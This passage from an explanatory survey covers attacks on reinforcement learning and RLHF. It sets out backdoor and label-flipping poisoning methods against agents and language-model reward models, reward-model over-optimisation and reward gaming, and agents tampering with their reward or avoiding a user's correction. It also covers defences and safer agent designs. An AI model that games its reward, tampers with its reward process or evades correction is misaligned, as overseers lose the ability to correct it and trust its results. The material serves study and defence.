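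*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) avoids this with an attack called Q-Incept, which also falsifies the record of the agent's actions. The attacker looks for steps where the agent took a good action, adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns to associate the target action with the good outcome, although it never took that action. In the example, the target action appears to lead to the stream of rewards worth 9, and the attacker adds the highest permitted reward, which is 1.

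| Attack on the first state | Apparent value of the target action | Apparent value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards of +1 and −1 | 1 | 8 |
| SleeperNets | 1 | 0 |
| SleeperNets, with rewards clipped to between 0 and 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Q-Incept, with rewards between 0 and 1 | 10 | 9 |

The next table compares how often agents took the target action in tests where all three attacks had to keep their rewards within the range they had observed. CAGE-2 is a simulated task of defending a computer network.

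| Task | Share of steps poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Highway merging | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

Q-Incept's contribution is that it works with plausible rewards. It needs at least as many poisoned steps as SleeperNets did without that limit on rewards. The attacker must also be able to change recorded actions, which the original SleeperNets attack doesn't require. Normal scores were mostly similar to those under the other two attacks. In Pacman, Q-Incept's average was lower (583, compared with 666 and 671), but the scores varied widely between training runs.

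How hard it is to plant a backdoor also depends on the structure of the task. Backdoors were easiest to plant in Breakout, where one wrong move often has no consequences. They were very hard to plant in highway merging, where a crash ends the episode and the attacker has no negative rewards to use.

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later extended backdoors to another kind of reward by planting them in language models that learn from automatically checked answers, for example to mathematics problems.

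All these attacks on agents use false rewards during training and a false observation later to trigger the behaviour. The attacker therefore has two budgets, one for the training data and one for the trigger. Someone who controls only the training data can still plant a backdoor and rely on the trigger appearing by chance, for instance by choosing an object the agent will encounter anyway.

### False observations during learning

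An attacker can also falsify observations during training without planting a trigger. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) showed that deep Q-networks are vulnerable to such attacks. The attacker trains a separate network on a reward function of their choosing, then manipulates the victim's training to make the victim learn that network's policy. According to *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), which summarises the experiment, the victim's average reward departed from its normal course after 12 epochs of training.

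The chain of states A, B and C shows how a false observation can corrupt learning even if every reward is correct. Suppose the agent already has the correct action values but is still learning, with the largest possible step size. In A, it tries going left, hits the wall and gets the true reward of $-0.1$. The attacker then shows it C instead of A. The best value in C is 1, so the estimate for going left in A becomes $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8$, higher than the 0.62 for going right.

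At the next step, the agent acts as if it were in C and goes right, which actually moves it from A to B. It gets a reward of $-0.1$ and observes B correctly, so it changes its estimate for going right in C from 1 to $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.62$. One false observation has now corrupted two estimates, including one for a state the agent never visited. The agent can correct both later, but only by trying the same moves again without interference.

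An agent that had finished learning would lose nothing here, because it goes right in every state. The learning agent receives the same altered signal but also trains on it. As in Fowl and colleagues' attack on classifiers with perturbed training images, the result is a wrong model, which stays wrong for some time after the attacker stops.

### Agents that keep learning

Reward poisoning usually counts as a training-time attack because false rewards have no effect on a policy whose parameters no longer change, unless the policy takes rewards as input.

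The argument fails if the agent keeps learning after deployment. Suppose the agent in the chain has learned the correct values but still updates its estimates with a step size of 0.1. An attacker blocks the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent receives 0 instead of 1. The estimate for going right in C falls by 10% each time, to $0.9^n$ after $n$ visits. After five visits it is 0.59, below the 0.62 for going left, and the agent starts to turn back just before the goal.

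With a step size of 0.01, the same change takes 48 visits, and with a step size of 0 it never happens. Reward poisoning can therefore still affect a deployed agent if it keeps learning, although slow learning gives its owner more time to notice the attack. Kiourti and colleagues likewise warn that agents that learn continually need better protection before anyone uses them where attackers can reach the learning algorithm.

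Classifiers that keep learning after deployment have the same problem. Gu and colleagues mention Autograph, which detected malicious network traffic and updated its rules while in use. Researchers found that an attacker could make it learn rules that matched harmless traffic, and so block legitimate users. This attack poisons the model, although the attacker only sends traffic to a working system, as in evasion.

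### Frozen agents that read their reward

False rewards can also affect a frozen agent if its last reward is one of its inputs. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.6, and follows a fixed rule of repeating its last action if the reward was at least 0.8 and switching otherwise. Without an attack, it soon settles on the better action.

An attacker who reports 0.79 instead of 1 makes the agent switch to the worse action. Reporting 0.81 instead of 0.6 then keeps it there. The rule has a decision boundary at 0.8, so the attacker has to lower the true reward of 1 by more than its margin of 0.2. This is an observation attack in which the falsified input is a reward. As in evasion, the effect ends when the attacker stops, because the agent returns to the better action as soon as it sees a true reward of 0.6.

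The distinction between training-time and test-time attacks becomes less clear if the agent remembers more than one reward. In in-context reinforcement learning, a transformer, the kind of neural network used for language models, takes a history of observations, actions and rewards as its input. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out that such a network can carry out a learning algorithm while its parameters stay fixed. An attacker who supplies false rewards at test time is then attacking that learning algorithm.

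For example, a frozen agent might try each action once and then always choose the one with the higher average reward in its history. If the attacker reports a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 on the first try of the better action, the agent chooses the worse one for as long as it keeps this history. A single false reward also trapped the learning agent in state A, but here the damage disappears when the agent starts with an empty history, because its parameters never changed.

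This affects the choice of defence. For the agent with the fixed rule, a defender can treat the reward as another input and train the agent to choose the same action when the reward changes slightly. But an in-context learner has to respond to rewards to learn which action is better. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* therefore aims to train the network to carry out an algorithm that is robust to corrupted rewards.

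### The altered signal and the state of learning

An attacker can alter an agent's observations or its rewards, either during training or after it. All four combinations occur, but the usual comparison pairs observations with trained agents and rewards with agents in training.

| Altered signal | Agent is not learning | Agent is learning |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Wrong actions while the attack lasts | Wrong estimates that can outlast the attack |
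| Reward | No effect, unless the agent reads its reward as an input | Reward poisoning, before or after deployment |

In a backdoor attack, which belongs in both columns, the attacker usually falsifies observations and rewards during training and then an observation afterwards. Other signals can also be used. The malicious simulator described at the beginning of this report plants backdoors by altering only transitions. The columns describe in-context learners correctly only if "learning" includes any lasting use of past experience, even when the parameters stay the same.

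## When the reward comes from a trained model

Nobody can write down a reward function for many language model tasks, such as answering a question helpfully. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to supply the reward. The reward model is in effect a classifier that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, so an attacker can poison its training data, as with any classifier. The reward model can also score unusual answers wrongly, and a policy trained on its scores will tend to find those answers.

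### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF usually starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

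Training minimises the negative log probability that the model gives to people's choices. This is the logistic loss of a two-class classifier whose input is a pair of answers and whose label is the preferred one.

The reward model's parameters then stay fixed while the language model, now the policy $\pi$, writes answers and learns from their scores. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

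where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It inverts the same relation to use $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

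### The price of reversing a preference

Suppose people compare answers A and B 100 times, and A wins 70 times. If the reward model can set the two scores freely, it matches this 70% win rate exactly, so A's score leads by $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$. If an attacker flips 21 of the 70 labels that favour A, the count becomes 49 to 51, A's lead becomes $\ln(49/51) \approx -0.04$, and the policy gets a higher reward for B.

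The new lead is small, but a weak KL penalty magnifies it. If the original model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy chooses A 99.98% of the time without the attack and 40% of the time with it.

A real reward model computes scores from features that many answers share, rather than keeping a separate score for each answer, so labels on one pair affect the scores of others. For example, suppose the score is a weight times the answer's length, and A is one unit longer than B. The data also contains 100 comparisons of two other answers, C and D, in which C is three units longer and wins 93 times.

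The weight is positive if the votes for longer answers have a larger total than the votes for shorter ones, with each vote multiplied by the difference in length. Here the totals are $70 + 3 \times 93 = 349$ and $30 + 3 \times 7 = 51$. Flipping 50 of the votes for C changes them to 199 and 201, so the weight becomes negative. The reward model then scores B above A, although none of the votes between A and B were flipped.

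Those 50 flips are the fewest that can make the weight negative. An attacker who only wants B to beat A therefore needs more than the 21 flips that would reverse that pair in isolation. But an attacker who wants shorter answers in general needs fewer than the $21 + 44 = 65$ flips it would take to reverse both pairs separately.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect for reward models with any number of fixed features. The labels affect the trained reward model only through one weighted sum per feature, so different sets of flips with the same sums produce the same model. If the attacker can also change the probability of a label by a fraction, linear programming finds the smallest total change to the labels that reaches those sums. Each extra feature can add a condition the attacker has to meet, and Kusaka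 and colleagues prove that a richer set of features never reduces the total change needed to reach the same target. Attackers can reduce the total change most when the comparisons far outnumber the features.

### Flipping labels to get longer answers

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator who can flip preference labels but can't edit prompts or answers. The annotator wants the model to write longer answers without becoming noticeably less safe. Longer answers cost more because providers often charge by the token.

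Their attack, RankPoison, starts with the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get similar scores from a reward model trained on clean labels, because flipping these labels should do little damage to how the poisoned model scores other answers. It then flips the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in length. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a harmlessness dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result.

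| Training labels | Average answer length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.41% |
| Random flips among pairs where the shorter answer won | 73.5 | 57.09% | 13.65% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.10% | 9.90% |
| RankPoison, with a filter for high-loss examples | 76.8 | 65.31% | 11.96% |

RankPoison lengthened the answers more than random flips did and harmed safety less. When Wang and colleagues left out the step that protects other judgements, 82.41% of the answers were longer, but 16.67% were harmful, which would make the attack easier to notice. The method can also plant a backdoor. The one they tested lengthened mainly the answers to questions starting with "How". All these attacks assume access to the whole preference dataset, which a single annotator would rarely have.

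The simple defence in the last row of the table removes the 5% of training examples with the highest loss. It prevented only part of the increase in answer length and raised the share of harmful answers. RankPoison picks pairs on which a false label hardly changes the loss, so the filter probably removed many correctly labelled examples instead.

Kusaka and colleagues looked for versions of RankPoison's attack that flip fewer comparisons, and tested them on models trained with DPO. On a dataset with 73,907 comparisons, these versions needed 8% to 13% fewer flips. On one with 160,800, they needed 20% to 30% fewer, but the attack also had less effect. For one model, the average increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. The number of flips did not fall on a small dataset with fewer comparisons than features, as their theory predicts. The theory assumes fixed features, but these models'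 features changed during training, so it doesn't guarantee that the attack works equally well with fewer flips.

### Preference poisoning in offline training

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who wants DPO to produce a particular target policy. The training is offline, meaning that the comparisons exist before it begins. The attacker can flip their labels but can't add comparisons or change the answers. The policies are log-linear, so the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of known features plus a constant for each prompt.

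Their method relies on a simple property of the DPO loss. Let $v$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer, and let $p$ be the probability that the current policy's implied scores give to the recorded preference. The pair contributes $-(1-p)\beta v$ to the gradient of the loss. If the attacker flips the label, it contributes $p\beta v$ instead. The difference is

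$$p\beta v + (1-p)\beta v = \beta v,$$

which doesn't depend on $p$ or on the policy's parameters. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training starts.

Training can end at the target policy only if the gradient there is zero. Let $g$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target. The attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors $\beta v$ add up to $-g$. Each label is either flipped or not, so linear programming doesn't solve this exactly, and even deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general.

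Yang and colleagues propose two approximate methods. One treats choosing the flips as a search for a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, with a penalty that discourages flipping the same label more than once. It is meant to find the fewest flips but is practical only for small datasets. The other is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the flip whose vector is most closely aligned with what remains of $-g$ and subtracts that vector, until the remainder is small or the budget runs out.

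They also prove limits on any such attack. Because each feature vector has a length of at most 1, one flip can move the gradient by at most $2\beta$. An exact attack therefore needs at least $\|g\|/(2\beta)$ flips, for example 15 if $\|g\|$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A stricter certificate also accounts for how similar the vectors' directions are, because a few flips can't add up to a large change if the vectors point in very different directions. Failing the certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists.

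In a test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the researchers flipped seven labels to define the target, then had both methods search for those flips. Both found all seven, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy one in about 0.0001 seconds. After training, the poisoned policy's probabilities differed from the clean policy's by a total of 0.224, but from the target's by only 0.012. The test shows that the methods can find an attack known to exist, but for an arbitrary target there may be no set of flips that works.

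### Removing the most influential comparisons

The same property helps a defender, because the length of $\beta v$ doesn't depend on which answer the label favours. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use this length to rank all comparisons by how much damage a flip could do. Their defence removes the top $K$ comparisons, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the defender expects. It doesn't try to identify which labels are false. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

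Let $N$ be the number of comparisons and $\delta$ the largest possible effect of a flip among the comparisons the defence keeps. Up to $K$ flips can change the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, wherever the attacker makes them. Removing honest comparisons adds a second error. Yang and colleagues use these two terms to bound the total effect on the policy. The guarantee fails if $K$ is smaller than the true number of flips, but with a larger $K$ the defence discards more honest data.

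They tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons, of which the attacker flipped 30%. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean data fell from 0.155 without the defence to 0.018 with it. This is the best case for the defence, because the defence removes the same comparisons that the attacker flipped.

Removing influential comparisons helped much less against the greedy targeted attack, lowering the divergence only from 0.1296 to 0.1176. Both policies behind these figures were trained with an extra penalty on parameter changes. When attacks are smaller, the defence and the penalty can do more harm than the flipped labels. The guarantees cover only log-linear policies, so they don't apply to a language model whose features change during training.

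### A policy that finds the reward model's errors

After training, the reward model is a fixed classifier, and the policy's answers are its inputs. A policy that maximises the score will produce answers that deserve a high score, but also answers that the reward model scores too highly. This resembles an attacker's search for adversarial examples, except that nobody intends any harm. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Over-optimisation is a form of reward gaming, not of reward tampering by the agent.

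An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The original model gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 for a superficial feature, such as a confident tone, that only the third answer has. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for the best policy gives the following averages.

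| Policy | Share of the worst answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| Trained with $\beta = 0.1$ | 9% | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| Trained with $\beta = 0.02$ | 86% | 0.626 | 0.471 |

Moderate optimisation mainly replaces the second answer with the first, so quality improves. Stronger optimisation favours the third answer. That answer was so rare at first that a test on typical answers might not have revealed the error in its score.

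### Measurements of over-optimisation

Measuring true quality at every stage of training would require many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

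They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score for best-of-$n$ sampling closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$ in the formula.

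Larger proxies and more comparisons raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't raise the best gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Over-optimisation can therefore still occur without a separate reward model.

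More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as having independent, normally distributed qualities. They prove that the greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is here the limit on the KL divergence. Raising $K$ far beyond $\log M$ can't increase the possible gain and risks over-optimisation.

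They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy reached closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Returns diminish quickly under this law, since increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

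The decline can also start early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model trained on legal questions with a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33.3%. On a larger test of 320 questions, the fully trained model missed 141 that it had answered correctly before training and corrected only 4 that it had missed. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

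An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score, so all its scores are wrong but it still ranks the answers correctly. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among finished answers. With these methods, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

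Random errors that are normally distributed and independent of quality don't explain the decline either. Gao and colleagues show that with such errors, the expected true score still rises with the proxy score, only more slowly. If the errors vary as much as the true scores, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true score 1 point above average. For quality to fall, the reward model must misjudge some of the highest-scoring answers especially badly, like the third answer in the example.

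### Limits of the likeness to adversarial examples

An adversarial image must stay within a small distance of the original, which guarantees that the correct label hasn't changed. A policy can write any text, so a high score may be an error or reflect a real improvement. Optimising against a reward model therefore often improves the policy at first, whereas a successful evasion attack is harmful by definition.

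The KL penalty depends on how improbable the new answers were under the original model, regardless of their content, whereas $\varepsilon$ limits the size of a change to an input. In the example with three answers, a policy that always gives the worst one has a divergence of only $\ln(1/0.02) \approx 3.9$, because the original model already gave that answer 2% of the time. Certificates that cover small changes to an input therefore guarantee little about a policy that can switch to an entirely different answer.

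The lack of a distance limit also means that adversarial training takes more human work. Altered images keep their labels, but when a policy finds a new kind of high-scoring answer, people have to judge whether it is actually good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last. As with image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to robustness. The survey describes reward models that reason before they score an answer, which did better than simpler ones on validation data but often did worse when a policy trained against them.

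Another difference is that in reinforcement learning, a wrong score changes the policy's parameters. With best-of-$n$ sampling, it affects only the choice of one answer, as in ordinary evasion. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the policy also learns from its own current behaviour. If a bad answer gets a high score, the policy gives similar answers more often, collects more false rewards for them, and moves further from the answers used to train the reward model.

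When a reward model scores an answer wrongly, the error is both a test-time failure of the reward model and a false training reward for the policy. Corruption-robust algorithms offer little help because a reward model can give every answer a wrong score, and the total error can keep growing as long as training continues.

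## Agents that tamper with their own reward

False rewards can come from an imperfect reward model or a poisoning attacker, but an agent can also produce them itself by interfering with the process that computes its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) divide this behaviour into two forms, changing the function that computes the reward and falsifying the information that the function receives.

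### Tampering with the reward function

An agent receives an observed reward, a number computed by a program called the implemented reward function. The designers expect this number to match the intended reward, which is what they want to encourage. That expectation depends on certain conditions, for example that nobody edits the program's code or corrupts the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the reward function if its actions break one of these conditions.

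In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. The observed reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_d D_t + \theta_r K_t,$$

where $D_t$ and $K_t$ are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area. The intended parameters are $\theta_d = 1$ and $\theta_r = -1$, but the program starts with the two values swapped. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both. Each parameter also has its own tile, and stepping on that tile switches the parameter between $-1$ and $1$.

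Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished pushing.

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to 1 and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward chooses the last plan. The second plan is also tampering, even though the agent changes nothing, because it prevents a correction the designers were relying on.

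Some versions of the game Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. This kind of tampering is often called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a button to stimulate themselves and forgot to eat.

### Tampering with the inputs

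In another version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in an observation of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to this observation, much like taping small pictures to a camera lens. By adding four, it can get a reward for four diamonds without moving the real one. This leaves the reward function's code intact, but its input no longer matches the true state.

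This is observation tampering in which the agent itself produces the false observation, and the reward function computes a reward from it. An outside attacker usually looks for the observation that most lowers the agent's reward, whereas the agent benefits from the one that most raises it.

If the agent and the reward function share a camera, pictures that fool the reward function also block the agent's view. Everitt and colleagues (2021) point out that this weakens the incentive to tamper, because the agent may need accurate observations to earn further reward. With separate sensors, the agent can falsify the reward function's input without blocking its own view.

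### Exploiting a reward that is left intact

An agent can also get a high reward for the wrong behaviour without tampering. In a boat racing game, a trained agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The program counted the targets correctly, but the designers were wrong to reward hitting them. A policy that finds answers which a reward model scores too highly is also exploiting a flawed reward without tampering with it.

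The border between exploiting a reward and tampering with its inputs is less clear. Everitt and colleagues (2021) treat input tampering as a special case of gaming, in which the agent fools the reward function by changing how its observations relate to the task. The classification depends on what the designers intended, because an ordinary MDP doesn't specify which tiles are part of the reward function and which are part of the task.

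The two problems still need different remedies. Rewarding the boat's finishing position would fix the racing game, but in the grid the agent would gain by replacing even a perfect reward function.

### Why an agent might tamper

The argument that agents will tamper with their reward has three premises: the agent can affect the process that produces its reward, doing so raises its observed reward more than doing the task would, and the agent chooses its actions to increase its observed reward.

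Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version of this argument. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a manipulating action that always yields 1 is available in every state. Every honest action yields at most $r < 1$ on average. Manipulating for ever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Acting honestly once and manipulating afterwards is worth at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so manipulation wins by at least

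$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \Big(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big) = 1 - r.$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are 10 and 9.8.

The incentive to tamper depends largely on the assumption that manipulation is always available. If the agent first has to spend $k$ steps without reward to gain control, tampering has a discounted return of $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, compared with $0.8/(1-\gamma)$ for doing the task. Tampering then gives the higher return only if $\gamma^k > 0.8$, which allows at most 2 steps of preparation with a discount factor of 0.9 and 22 with a factor of 0.99. Agents that give more weight to distant rewards therefore have an incentive to carry out longer tampering plans.

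Whether an agent can tamper with its reward depends on where it acts. An agent that learns in a simulator can't tamper if its reward is computed by a separate program it can't reach. An agent that learns while acting in the real world may be able to, because its reward process is part of that world. Everitt and colleagues (2021) wrote that agents at the time were mostly incapable of serious tampering, though they mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' moods to get more likes. Designers can isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect such barriers to hold as agents become more capable.

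The second premise also has exceptions. An agent gains nothing by tampering if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, or if the agent can get the maximum by doing the task. For most real tasks, an agent that can reach the reward process can get a perfect score more easily by tampering than by doing the task.

### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

The third premise is the most disputed. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is a signal that changes an agent during training, and that the agent need not come to value it. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. A simple one, REINFORCE, makes the update

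$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $a$ is the action the agent took, $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ is a running average of past rewards. An above-average reward makes that action more likely in similar situations. A possible reward for an action the agent has never taken doesn't appear in the formula.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but its past rewards strengthened decisions about rubbish, so it has no obvious reason to want the button pressed. It might even avoid pressing the button, because the reward would train it to press the button instead of tidying.

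A common reply is that training selects for agents that get high rewards, and that reward seekers get the highest. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward during training. If the robot gets a reward exactly when the rubbish is in the bin, a robot that cares about tidiness earns as much reward as one that cares about reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but didn't produce people who care only about that.

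Some algorithms are also guaranteed to find the policy with the highest reward, which would include tampering. For agents that learn from experience, these guarantees typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and no real-world agent explores that thoroughly. An agent that attempts a certain kind of tampering once in a million episodes on average has about a 10% chance of attempting it at all in 100,000 episodes.

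An agent that tries to tamper with its reward once in a thousand episodes will do so about 100 times in 100,000 episodes, and each success makes the next attempt more likely. Turner accepts that an agent that presses its reward button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects. Reinforcement can therefore produce tampering in an agent that doesn't care about reward as such.

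The objection is also weaker for agents that plan by predicting their future rewards and choosing the plan with the highest total, since these agents select actions for reward by construction. In principle, policy-gradient training could also produce a network that plans this way internally. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued more broadly, against Turner's essay, that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

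Language models are a further complication because, unlike Turner's robot, they have usually read about reward before reinforcement learning starts. They can therefore reason from the start about how to get a high reward, and training can strengthen this reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse the effect of pretraining.

Reinforcement learning does not by definition produce agents that seek reward. Whether a particular agent tampers with its reward depends on its algorithm, what it knew before training, and whether successful tampering happened during training.

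### Judging plans by the current reward function

Designers can also try to make the third premise false. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent should evaluate future states with its current reward function. An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximises the expected value of $\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ are the reward function's parameters at future step $t$. Schmidhuber's agent instead maximises the expected value of $\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_k)$.

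In the grid, the parameters start at $\theta_d = -1$ and $\theta_r = 1$. If the agent sets both to 1 and delivers everything, it now scores $-1 + 2 = 1$ per step, because it ignores the change. Delivering only the rocks scores 2. The agent therefore has no reason to step on the parameter tiles.

The agent may still have a reason to avoid the user. If the user corrected its reward function, the agent would later bring in the diamond and remove the rocks, which is bad according to its current reward function. An agent that takes this into account protects its current reward function, even though the function is wrong, and delivers the rocks.

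Everitt and colleagues (2021) also describe an agent that ignores this effect and plans as if all its future actions would follow the current reward function. It neither seeks nor avoids changes to the function. In the grid, it passes the user, receives the correction and delivers the diamond. However, it also does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidental damage.

The proof that this second agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depends only on the state. The first assumption fails if other people can inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

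In another design, the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown intended reward. Falsifying the evidence doesn't change the intended reward, so the agent has no reason to do it. It does have a reason to gather more evidence, and Everitt and colleagues (2021) warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. Designers must also specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, and a mistake in that specification can make the agent ignore valid corrections.

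None of this prevents input tampering, since the current reward function will still count fake diamonds. One proposed remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of the raw observation. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its lens can know that they are fake, so its belief needn't include them. But the reward function then has to interpret the agent's internal states correctly. If retraining changes the network's representation of "probably a diamond" from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$, an unchanged reward function will reward the opposite of what it did before.

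These designs also require an agent that evaluates imagined futures. A policy trained in the usual way on the rewards it receives will still learn from tampered rewards. An agent that follows its current reward function will also do so when that function is badly written.

### The corrupt-reward model

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study what an agent can learn about the true reward when some observed rewards may be false. They add a corruption function $C_s$ to a Markov decision process, so that in state $s$ with true reward $\dot r$, the agent observes $\hat r = C_s(\dot r)$. The model covers faulty sensors, badly written rewards and tampering, because it describes only the reward the agent observes, whatever caused it. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that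 knows which rewards are false.

Without further assumptions, no agent can do well. Suppose a household robot observes a reward of 1 per step for standing in the shower, where water has short-circuited its sensor, and 0.8 for baking cakes. If the observed rewards are true, the shower is better. But the true rewards could also be 0 for the shower and 0.2 for baking, corrupted to 1 and 0.8, in which case baking is better. The robot observes the same numbers in both cases, so it can't tell which activity is better.

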